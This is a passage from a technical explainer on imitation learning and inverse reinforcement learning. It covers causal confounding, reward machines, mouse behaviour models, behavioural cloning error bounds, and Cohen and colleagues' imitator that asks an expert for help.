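The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the doctor chooses. Its effect grows if the learner keeps prescribing A and the readings stay high:

| High readings in a row on drug A | Belief that A suits the patient, counting own actions | Belief that A suits the patient, with interventions |
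|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

In the middle column, the learner becomes more confident in drug A each time the drug fails. After one failure, the learner prescribes A again with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. With interventions, the probability is 30%.

Ortega and colleagues show the same effect in a game with five levers. The best lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who knows the best one pulls it 60% of the time. A learner that counted its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs of 20 pulls. A learner that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation above shows why to expect it.

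The error does little harm if the observations quickly reveal the context. In the drug example, each prescription of A multiplies the odds by 9, but each high reading divides them by only 3. If a suitable drug worked in 95% of months instead of 80%, each high reading would divide the odds by 12, and the learner would slowly correct its error.

Choosing actions from the corrected predictions amounts to Thompson sampling: the learner draws a context and does what the expert would do in it. Ortega and colleagues note that this approaches the expert's policy under broad conditions. But it doesn't close every imitation gap. In the Tiger problem, the expert doesn't listen in any context, so this learner would still open a door at random.

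To calculate the corrected beliefs, the learner has to know how the doctor's choices depend on the hidden context. If it doesn't, it can learn from an expert who answers questions during training. The learner chooses an action, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and training moves the learner's prediction towards the expert's answer. A fixed set of demonstrations is not enough in general. If the learner picks drug B where the record has A, the record doesn't show how that patient would have responded to B. Another patient in the record did get B, but may be of the other type. More records don't solve this, so the learner needs some assumption about what is hidden.

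Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. In their imagined example, a fast-food assistant makes up a claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but it later repeats the claim because it still treats its own earlier statement as evidence.

### When imitation is still possible

A learner can sometimes match an expert's performance without seeing everything the expert sees. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out exactly when this is possible, using a causal diagram that has an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. The factors include the expert's reward, which the learner never observes.

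One example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also watch. In a simplified version, the recorded situation and the light each take one of two values at random, and a driver should accelerate only when the two match. Drivers who see both always earn a reward of 1. In the recordings, they accelerate half the time whatever the situation. A learner that copies this earns 0.5 on average, and no policy based on the recordings alone can do better.

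Imitation fails here because the light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If drivers reacted to the light but it did not affect the reward, the learner could match their reward by accelerating as often as they do in each recorded situation.

The general rule uses the diagram with every arrow out of the action X deleted. The learner needs a set of observable inputs Z such that, in this reduced diagram, X gives no further information about the reward Y once Z is known. If such a set exists, copying P(x | z) gives the learner the same distribution of rewards as the expert. Otherwise, no policy calculated from the record can guarantee this in every world that fits the original diagram.

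The blood pressure example fails this test because blood pressure affects both the treatment and the outcome. A learner that copies the doctors' overall rates gives treatment A to a random quarter of patients, so only 62.5% of patients get the right treatment. Giving everyone treatment B would raise that to 75%.

The rule also shows how an extra input can make a learner imitate the expert less well. Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left lane, whose braking depends on both the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward. When the left car brakes and the light is off, the weather is the more likely cause. Among cases where the left car's braking is the same, the driver's reaction to the light is therefore linked to the weather, and so to the reward. A learner that can't see the light can't reproduce this link. In the test, the distance from the expert's distribution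 of rewards was 0.002 for a learner that ignored the left car and 0.29 for one that used every available input.

Even when the diagram gives no general guarantee, the numbers in the record may make imitation possible. If the doctor's reward depends only on a measurement in the record, a policy that matches the doctor's distribution of that measurement also matches the distribution of rewards, though the same rewards may go to different patients. To find such a policy, the learner has to work out from the record how each treatment would change the measurement, which is possible for only some diagrams. When Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data, the distance from the expert's rewards was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for plain copying.

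These results cover a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to a series of decisions, where each action can change what the learner sees next. The learner then needs a suitable set of inputs for every action, which may mean ignoring part of the history. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the conditions from cloning to IRL. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning with the right inputs matched the expert, and IRL with the right inputs did better because it also had some information about the form of the reward.

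All of these conditions depend on having the right diagram, which the record may not be able to confirm. The drone recordings would look the same whether or not the tail light affected the drivers' reward, so someone who knows about driving has to decide whether to include that arrow. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues address problems where the diagram may not be available. They use partial identification, which works with the whole range of answers that the data allow instead of a single one.

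## What if the goal, and not the world, has memory?

An expert may also keep track of how much of a task is done, which no instrument can measure. A doctor who wants three normal readings in a row may choose a more reliable drug after two than after none, even if the patient's condition is the same. Unlike the result of a private test, this progress is in the record, because anyone who knows the goal can count the readings. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to work out both what the doctor wants and what the doctor is counting.

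### Goals that no reward on the present state can express

A corridor has three cells, with a key in the left cell and a locked door in the right one. A traveller starts in the middle and wants to collect the key, then open the door. From the middle cell, the best move is left the first time and right the second. A reward that depends only on the cell and the move ranks the two moves the same way both times. At best it makes them equal, and then heading straight for the locked door scores as well as fetching the key first. As with the doctor who alternated drug and rest, an observer who assumes such a reward would conclude that the traveller has no preference.

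The rule "never do this twice" causes the same problem. Suppose a doctor may give an injection only once, and the injection leaves no trace in the recorded state. Any reward on the present state that makes the doctor give it at one visit also makes the doctor give it at the next. Adding "has the key" or "has had the injection" to the state would solve both problems.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole runs. They prove that some tasks of each type have no matching Markov reward. For example, suppose a doctor may choose drug A or drug B but must use the same one for every reading. If "always A" and "always B" are both optimal, then each drug is optimal at each reading, so switching drugs with the reading is also optimal, which the task forbids. Abel and colleagues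 also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward in a finite environment or shows that none exists.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions for a Markov reward to exist. The expert's preferences must satisfy the four usual axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time, which lets past events change how much the future counts but not which of two futures is better. A ban on second injections violates the fifth axiom, because an injection next month is good for a patient who has had none and bad for a patient who has had one.

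Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express some goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of these three types. A doctor who dislikes variation between patients is risk-sensitive in this sense. Giving the reward a memory does not help, because the spread of the total reward is not itself an expected total reward.

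### Reward machines

For goals that only need a memory, a reward machine supplies it. The machine has a few nodes, one of them the starting node, and it reads a label L(s) for each state s the expert enters. From node u, the label ℓ moves the machine to node δ(u, ℓ) and pays the reward ρ(u, ℓ). The machine for the corridor has three nodes:

| Node | On entering the key's cell | On entering the door's cell | On entering the middle |
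|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no key yet | go to node 1, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| 1: has the key | stay, reward 0 | go to node 2, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| 2: finished | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

Now treat each pair (s, u) of a cell and a node as a single state. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

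r(s, u, a, s′) = ρ(u, L(s′))

Both depend only on the present pair, the action and the next state, so the pairs form an ordinary MDP, called the product MDP. With γ = 0.9, going left from the middle is worth 0.81 at node 0, and going right about 0.66. At node 1, going left is still worth 0.81 but going right is worth 1, which explains why the traveller changes direction. The product MDP has only nine states, however long the traveller takes.

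An observer who knows the arrows between nodes can therefore run standard IRL on the pairs, but usually has to find the arrows too. Limiting the number of nodes also makes the hypothesis testable, because a three-node machine fits only an expert who acts in at most three different ways in any one state, whereas a reward over whole histories fits any behaviour.

### Searching for a probable machine

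In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) look for the reward machine that best combines simplicity with a good fit to the expert's actions. The observer sees the states, labels and actions, but not the rewards or the machine's nodes. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the number of nodes and the possible reward values.

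For any candidate machine R, the labels so far determine the current node, so the observer can solve the product MDP and calculate the value Q of each action. With λᵢ for the labels before the expert's i-th action, the probability of R given the data D is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ exp( αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, aᵢ) ) / Σₐ exp( αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, a) )

A higher α means an expert who makes fewer mistakes, and Topper and colleagues set it to 50. The prior P(R) assigns higher probability to machines in which most labels give no reward and leave the node unchanged.

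Bayesian IRL usually averages over many probable rewards, but it is unclear what the average of two automata would be. Topper and colleagues instead search for a single best machine by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate so as not to get stuck:

1. Start with a random machine.
2. Change each arrow and each reward at random with probability p, making at least one change.
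3. Accept the new machine with probability min(1, F^(1/T) · G), where F is the ratio of the new machine's fit to the old one's and G is the ratio of their priors.
4. Gradually lower p and the "temperature" T, and repeat.

They had first tried changing one entry at a time, but escaping from a poor machine often took several changes at once. They also modified the acceptance rule. Standard annealing raises both the prior ratio and the likelihood ratio to the power 1/T, which makes the prior almost irrelevant, so they raise only the likelihood ratio. Suppose rewards can take two values, and a new three-node machine has one more arrow leading back to its own node and one more reward of zero than the current machine. Their prior then favours the new machine by a factor of 9. If the new machine also makes the expert's actions e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable and T is 200, the modified rule accepts it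 6% of the time. The standard rule would accept it 0.7% of the time, hardly more than with no prior.

Topper and colleagues tested the search on three small grids. They trained a learner on each inferred machine and scored it by the true reward:

| Task | Nodes | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, avoid lava, and dry off first if wet | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
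| Bring coffee to an office without hitting the decorations | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 4 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner beat the expert on both coffee tasks because the expert made random mistakes, as the behavioural model assumes, and the learner did not copy them.

With a suitable temperature schedule, the search should eventually reach the highest-scoring machine, but Topper and colleagues do not prove that this is the true one. If two machines predict the same actions, only the prior can make one score higher than the other. The learner also acted in the same grid as the expert, so its scores are evidence that it performed well, but not that it inferred the correct goal.

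The charger task comes from earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who used demonstrations to infer a specification, a yes-or-no rule about whole runs that is often written in temporal logic. According to Topper and colleagues, that method compares every pair of candidate rules, which was feasible for 930 candidates. Reward machines give millions of candidates and trillions of pairs, so the comparison would take weeks or months. Memarian and colleagues inferred an automaton using a teacher who says which sequences achieve the goal. They found that IRL without memory often recovered no reward on tasks of this type.

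### Using differences in behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does give a recovery theorem, but it requires much more data. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the labels, and the exact probability of each action in each state after every label sequence up to some length, but again can't see the rewards or nodes. The expert follows the maximum entropy policy for the product MDP.

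The method relies on the fact that if the expert acts differently in the same state after two label sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. The traveller in the corridor goes mostly left after "middle" and mostly right after "middle, key, middle", so the machine needs at least two nodes.

Shehab and colleagues collect every such pair of sequences and give them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each possible arrow is one true-or-false variable. The conditions are that every node has exactly one arrow for each label and that the two sequences in each pair end at different nodes. The solver tries one node, then two, and so on until a machine meets these conditions. Once the arrows are fixed, ordinary IRL on the product MDP finds the rewards.

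If the world has |S| states and the true machine has at most n nodes, label sequences of length |S|·n² are enough to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one. Suppose a candidate machine passes every test up to that length but sends a longer pair of sequences to the same node when it should separate them. The world, the true machine and the candidate, run side by side, have at most |S|·n² joint positions, so each longer sequence visits some position twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits does not change where the sequence ends. After enough cuts, the pair is short enough to be one of the tests, and the candidate would have failed it.

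In practice, much shorter sequences can be enough. In one task, a robot patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. The theorem calls for sequences of 256 labels, but with sequences of up to six, the solver found only the true machine, in six versions with the nodes numbered differently. A nine-cell version with a hallway needed sequences of up to nine labels, because the robot passes through the hallway between rooms. Shehab and colleagues also assumed that repeating a label never changes the node, which cut the number of pairs on the first patrol task from 168,341 to 7,264.

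A block-stacking task shows what the theorem leaves open. A robot has to build configuration a and then b without passing through d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through d, it receives a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. The solver found more than 1,000 four-node machines that fit, because arrows can run between the success and failure nodes without affecting behaviour. The smallest machine had three nodes and used one node for both outcomes. It can still give a larger reward for success on arrival, which is a form of potential shaping, but the node no longer shows whether the robot succeeded.

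Exact action probabilities are also a demanding requirement. In a finite record, the estimated probabilities after two sequences almost always differ slightly, even if both lead to the same node, so the observer needs to test whether a difference is real. The final version of the paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to demonstrations and adds a robotic arm and real data from mice.

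### Inferring the labels too

So far, someone has had to decide which events matter. An observer who labels each of the doctor's visits by blood pressure alone can't discover that the doctor is counting dizzy spells. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action probabilities after each sequence of raw states, but sees no rewards, nodes or labels.

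The solver now chooses a label for every state as well as the arrows. If two state sequences end in the same state but the expert acts differently after each, the labels and arrows together must send those sequences to different nodes. The sufficient length is still |S|·n², by the same loop-cutting argument.

The number of state sequences grows exponentially with their length, though. On the patrol task, sequences of up to nine states gave 414 million pairs, which took up about 25 GB. Many of them are redundant, because extending a sequence adds nothing new if the machine stays at the same node. Shehab and colleagues therefore ask the expert only about informative pairs:

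1. Solve the problem with short sequences, which leaves many candidate machines.
2. Look for pairs of longer sequences that about half of the candidates send to the same node and the other half to different nodes.
3. Check whether the expert acts differently after the two sequences.
4. If so, discard the candidates that sent them to the same node, and repeat with longer sequences.

In a warehouse task, a robot had to collect and drop off items in turn while avoiding a danger zone. Sequences of up to three states left more than 150,000 candidates, of which Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000. With 250 questions at each length and the larger of two sample sizes, only the true machine and labels remained by length 12 in all 15 trials, apart from differences in naming. Asking random questions had made no progress by length 20. On the patrol task, 96.6% of trials succeeded by length 13 with the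 larger sample. The memory needed for the pairs fell to about 0.15 GB, and the average running time from two hours to one.

These questions are about what the expert would do after a particular history, so a fixed record may not contain the answers. If the expert is a doctor, the observer could again use written case histories. The grids in these tests had only 16 cells, and Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation, not a complete practical method.

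### Mice whose goals change

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, use a looser model of memory for real animals. In their model, called SWIRL, an animal is always in one of a few hidden modes, such as looking for water or heading home. Each mode z has its own reward,

r_z(sₜ₋₁, sₜ, a)

which can depend on the previous state as well as the present one. The next mode is random, with probabilities P(z′ | z, s) that depend on the present mode and on where the animal is. A mouse at the water port, for example, may be likely to switch to exploring.

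Modes resemble the nodes of a reward machine, but an expert with a reward machine plans across nodes, so the traveller fetches the key because the door will yield a reward later. In SWIRL, the policy for each mode is the maximum entropy policy for that mode's reward alone, so an animal looking for water ignores what it will want afterwards. This assumption seems more natural for a thirsty mouse than for a doctor following a treatment plan.

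To fit the model, Ke and colleagues repeatedly infer which mode the animal was in at each moment from the current reward estimates, then adjust the rewards and switching probabilities to make the recorded behaviour more probable. They tested this on a simulated animal that moved between home and a water port, where it could drink only once per visit. Only the full model, with location-dependent switching and rewards that depend on the previous state, recovered the true rewards accurately.

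The main real dataset came from ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One location supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps and fitted the model to 80% of them. On the remaining 20%, the full model predicted behaviour better than maximum entropy IRL with a single reward, and better than versions of SWIRL without the previous state or the location-dependent switching. Extending the window to three or four locations improved the predictions further.

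The model found a water mode, a home mode and an exploring mode without being given the location of the port or the entrance. In the exploring mode, the reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mouse arriving from elsewhere, the reward for reaching the port was 0.7.

Rewards with memory predicted worse on a second dataset, which recorded mice wandering in an empty arena as sequences of actions such as sniffing and grooming. The best version used only the present action in the reward, though it still let that action influence the switches between modes. Ke and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may have no memory beyond this, but they also blame how they prepared the data. They had merged repeated actions and kept only the nine most common, so a single step could cover very different lengths of time. The comparison still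 shows that adding memory to the reward does not automatically improve prediction on new data.

### Is the memory in the goal or in the world?

The reward for leaving the water port may reflect the port's memory rather than what mice want. The port gives no more water until 90 seconds have passed, so even a mouse that wants only water has a good reason to leave.

Suppose the record shows only where the mouse is. It drinks, leaves and comes back about 90 seconds later. One explanation is that the port is empty for 90 seconds after each drink. Another is that the port always has water, but a drink satisfies the mouse for 90 seconds. An observer could model the port as part of the world, with the states "full" and "empty", or model the mouse's goal as a reward machine with the nodes "thirsty" and "satisfied". Both models also need a count of the seconds. The combined MDP has the same states,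 transitions and rewards either way, only with different names. The two explanations predict the same movements, so no amount of data from this labyrinth could distinguish them.

An automaton can represent memory in the goal or in the world. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Icarte et al., 2019) uses a learned reward machine as a program's memory in worlds with a hidden state. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone et al., 2025) studies decision processes in which the automaton describes the world's memory. Finding an automaton that fits is therefore no evidence about where the memory belongs. The methods of Topper and colleagues and of Shehab and colleagues assume it belongs to the goal, because they take the transition probabilities as known. If the world has a memory that those probabilities leave out, the inferred reward machine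 may represent that memory as part of the goal.

Recording what the port delivers would help. If a mouse returns after 20 seconds and finds no water, the world has a memory. But the mouse's goal might have one as well, and mice that know the port will rarely come back so soon. A better test is to change the port so that it always gives water, and then wait for the mouse to discover this:

| Explanation | Port refills after 90 seconds | Port always has water |
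|---|---|---|
| The mouse always wants water | Drinks, leaves, returns | Stays and keeps drinking |
| One drink satisfies the mouse for 90 seconds | Drinks, leaves, returns | Drinks, leaves, returns |

An observer who had put the port's memory into the reward would wrongly predict that the mouse still leaves.

A doctor who always tries two cheap drugs before an expensive one may be following an insurer's rule or a personal preference for caution. If the doctor also treats patients whose insurers have no such rule, and knows which patients they are, comparing existing prescriptions for the two groups can separate the two explanations.

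## Can an expert be imitated without learning the objective?

Yes. A learner can copy an expert's actions without knowing what the expert wants or how the world works, so behavioural cloning survives the loss of the Markov property better than IRL does. If the expert follows a policy π, the probability of a whole record is

P(record) = P(o₀) · Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The terms for the world are the same for every policy, so the learner can ignore them and choose the policy that maximises Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ). Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make this argument for an MDP, and it also holds when the next observation depends on the whole history. An IRL learner can't ignore the world's terms, because it has to work out what would happen under each trial reward.

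Imitators need no assumptions about the world, a point Cohen and colleagues call mundane. The expert's policy is the harder part, because the learner has to predict the expert's actions from whatever part of the past the expert uses.

### Memory in the expert's policy

A cloned policy that uses only the current state can fail even in a Markov world. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the example of an expert on a line of 1,000 positions who picks left or right at random, keeps going that way and always reaches an end in time. A fixed policy that uses only its current position can't take its previous direction into account, so it wanders and sometimes runs out of time, however much data it was trained on.

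Human demonstrators have this kind of memory too. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested a simulated furniture-assembly robot whose policy takes two frames as input and predicts several actions at once. The robot succeeded most often after learning from a person if it carried out several actions before looking again. When it learned from a script that used only the current and previous states, it did best if it looked again after every action. Adding memory-dependent behaviour to the script brought back the advantage of committing to several actions. Committing probably helps because it lets the robot follow a plan that it would otherwise forget.

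A more direct remedy is to give the learner the history. *Chronos* (2026) does this for robot tasks in which the right action depends on what came before as well as on the current view. To imitate the doctor who alternates between drug and rest, the only history the learner needs is the last action.

But a learner may need an enormous amount of data if nothing indicates which part of the history matters. Suppose an expert does the same thing at every visit until the last, when it chooses between two drugs by an arbitrary rule based on the whole history. If there are N equally likely histories, N records will miss about 37% of them, and the learner can only guess the choice for those. With four possible readings after each of 11 visits, N is about 4.2 million. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses experts of this kind to prove that the data needed to match an arbitrary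 history-dependent expert can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

### Do small errors grow?

A clone that predicts the expert's records well may still do badly when it acts, because its mistakes lead to situations that the records don't cover. Ross and Bagnell gave the classical analysis in 2010. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε per step on the expert's own runs. By step t, the chance that it has made a mistake is at most tε, and after the first mistake every later action could be wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions is therefore at most of the order of T²ε. With an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 4 for 20 visits and 100 for 100 visits, so over 100 visits every one could go wrong. Ross and Bagnell also designed a training method that reduces the bound to Tε when the learner can recover from a mistake.

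Foster and colleagues get a better result by considering whole runs. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. Their runs are the same until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. They earn the same reward unless they disagree, in which case the learner loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. The learner's average loss is therefore at most Rρ.

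Foster and colleagues then show that maximising Σ log π keeps ρ small. Suppose the expert never randomises and is one of a finite set Π of candidate policies. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound doesn't explicitly include the length of the run, T. Suppose each normal month earns a reward of 1, treatment lasts 12 months and the learner considers 1,000 policies. Given 10,000 records, the learner loses at most about 0.1 normal months, with 95% confidence. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

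The classical result is still correct for a given ε, but it combines two worst cases that don't occur together. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the error per step is largest only when the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, and then most runs have no mistakes that could compound.

If the expert randomises, the guaranteed loss generally shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. When every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T². Foster and colleagues prove that even a learner who can question the expert during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the candidate policies.

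These bounds also hold for history-dependent policies. Foster and colleagues work with MDPs, but they allow any number of states and a different policy at each step, so a history can serve as the state. They do this for language models, where the state is all the text so far. The difficulty is that Π can be very large. With 12 visits, two drugs, two possible readings and a given first reading, there are about 5.6 million histories at which the doctor might have to choose a drug. If Π contains every deterministic rule, the learner needs about 370 million records to guarantee a loss of at most one normal month. If Π contains only rules that use the previous drug and the latest reading, each rule covers just five situations, including the first visit. There are 32 such rules, and about 690 records are enough for the same guarantee.

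Foster and colleagues' experiments show a similar difference. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone's loss did not grow as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. But a small language model that learned to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences. The bracket task is the closest of their tests to a world with memory, because it requires remembering every open bracket. They also found that the expert becomes more complex as the sequences get longer.

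The guarantee also depends on realizability, the assumption that the expert is among the candidates. A learner without memory gives the alternating doctor's 20 actions a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰. Foster and colleagues add a term to the bound for cases where the expert is not among the candidates, but here that term is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

Two newer papers find other limits. In continuous control, such as steering, a clone's actions nearly always differ slightly from the expert's. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that some growth in error with the length of the run may be unavoidable in this setting, because the records only show that the clone matches the expert near the expert's own path. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies experts who give noisy feedback, and favours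 training on the learner's own runs. The error bound for its main method has a term proportional to the length of the run. A second method's bound doesn't depend on that length, but it is proportional to the number of candidate policies instead of the logarithm of that number.

### An imitator that asks for help

Foster and colleagues' results assume many runs that each start afresh, but a doctor can't restart a patient's life after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator in a world that never resets, even for training. How the world and the expert behave may depend on everything that has happened so far.

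The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of possible expert policies and gives each a prior weight w(π). At every step, it does the following:

1. Update the weight of each policy according to how well it predicted the expert's past actions.
2. Rank the policies by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these top policies gives it, and take the action with that probability.
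4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the expert to choose the action.

In symbols, with h for the history so far,

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) · Π π(aₖ | hₖ)

π_α(a | h) = min π(a | h)

θ(h) = 1 − Σₐ π_α(a | h)

The product runs over the steps where the expert chose the action, the minimum is over the top policies, and θ is the probability of asking. The product leaves out the imitator's own actions, so they never count as evidence about the expert.

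Suppose four policies have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and α is 0.1. The third policy's weight is less than a tenth of the first three combined, so the imitator considers only the first two. One prescribes the mild drug with probability 70% and the strong drug with probability 30%, while the other gives each 50%. The imitator prescribes each drug with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 50% for the mild drug and 30% for the strong one, and asks the doctor the remaining 20% of the time. As the doctor's answers show which policy is right, the top policies agree more and the imitator asks less.

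### Five theorems

Suppose the expert's true policy is on the list with prior weight w\*. Let |A| be the number of possible actions, and let

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w\* + 12)

Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. Summed over all time,

E[ Σ θ(hₜ)³ ] ≤ s

The sum of the cubes of θ is finite, so θ has to shrink, but the imitator can keep asking questions. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would still ask roughly 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

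Theorem 2 is about the chance that the true policy always stays among the top ones:

P( the true policy is always in the top set ) ≥ 1 − α/w\*

The remaining theorems cover the case where it does stay there. Theorem 3 takes the difference between the imitator's own probability for each action and the expert's, and adds up these differences over all actions to get a gap Dₜ at each step. If α is less than w\*,

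E[ Σ Dₜ³ ] ≤ s / (1 − α/w\*)

so the imitator's choices approach the expert's.

Theorem 4 compares the whole course of events with what would have happened if the expert had always acted. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much evidence the first t steps would give, on average, that the imitator was involved:

KLₜ ≤ s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w\*)² − log(1 − α/w\*)

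The right-hand side grows more slowly than t, so the evidence per step falls to zero.

Theorem 5 is about disasters. Suppose some event within the first t steps would have had probability p if the expert had always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true policy stays in the top set, is at most

t²s / [ log( t²s / 27p ) − 3 log log( 1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3) ) ]³

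This falls to zero as p does, though very slowly. Cohen and colleagues value the result because, unlike earlier theory, it assumes no limit on how bad an outcome can be. Theorems 4 and 5 also require that neither the world nor the expert reacts to who chose an action. A patient who ignores advice from machines would break this condition.

The proof of Theorem 1 starts with a simpler problem, where a learner predicts a sequence and sees every item. A weighted average of the n most probable models approaches the truth, and so does the average of the top n − 1. The nth model must then approach the truth too, unless its weight is too small to affect the average, and the rule with α excludes such models. The top models' predictions therefore converge, and the squares of the leftover probability have a finite sum. But the imitator learns about the expert only when it asks, which happens with probability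 θ, and this extra factor of θ turns the squares into cubes.

Theorem 2 holds because the reciprocal of the true policy's weight does not rise on average. It starts at 1/w\*, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w\*. While the true policy is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed the expert's probability for any action, so the differences in Theorem 3 add up to exactly θ. With probability θ, the expert chooses the action, so no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the expert. In the example with two drugs, if the first policy is the true one, the patient gets the strong drug with probability 36% instead of 30%. Theorems 4 and 5 come from multiplying these factors over time.

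### A test with half a million possible experts

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible experts. A client leaves if the recommendations fit another set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one.

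With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation at only about 12,300 of those steps, so the imitator asked for help about 4% of the time when one was needed. It was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. For one possible recommendation, the most probable policy gave a probability of 0.22, but other top policies gave values from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11, the lowest of these.

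The theorems give much weaker guarantees. There are 17 possible actions, including doing nothing. If all the policies start with equal weight, the bound in Theorem 1 is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

An imitator that asked at all 32,768 steps would reach a sum of only 32,768, so the bound doesn't limit its questions. Theorem 5 is even less practical, because its bound falls below 1 in this example only if the expert's probability of causing the event is less than about 1 in 10^(2.7 × 10¹⁹). Theorem 2 gives a more useful bound, a chance of at most about 5 in a billion that the true policy ever drops out of the top set.

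The test was also easier than some cases the theory covers, because the travel agent's choices depend only on which client is asking now. It shows that the imitator can work with many candidate experts, but not that it can learn from an expert whose choices depend on a long history.

### What the imitator depends on

The most demanding assumption is realizability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unrealistic, and only suggest that a close approximation to the expert might be enough. Suppose the list contains only policies without memory, and the expert is the doctor who alternates between drug and rest. The policies that give the drug about half the time will come to dominate the list. The imitator asks when its candidates disagree, but these all make the same mistake, so it will stop asking and toss a coin at each visit instead of alternating.

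A longer list makes this less likely but weakens the bounds. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every policy that a program can compute in linear time, with a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length. For an expert whose program is 1,000 bits long, w\* is around 10⁻³⁰¹. α must be even smaller, so the bound in Theorem 1 is over 10¹²⁰⁰.

The designer must also choose α without knowing w\*. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below w\*, but have no general method for estimating w\*. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true policy, and if it is too small, the imitator asks more often than necessary. Letting the expert act alone at first can help, because the evidence usually raises the true policy's weight before the imitator takes over. It helps much less if the candidates differ only in rare situations that come up one at a time.

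The expert has to remain available, since the imitator can need help with a new situation at any time. The expert's choices must also depend only on the history that both the expert and the imitator can see, so the expert can't rely on private test results. The imitator aims to match the expert, including the expert's mistakes, rather than to do better.

### Using an imitator to restrain a reward-seeking program

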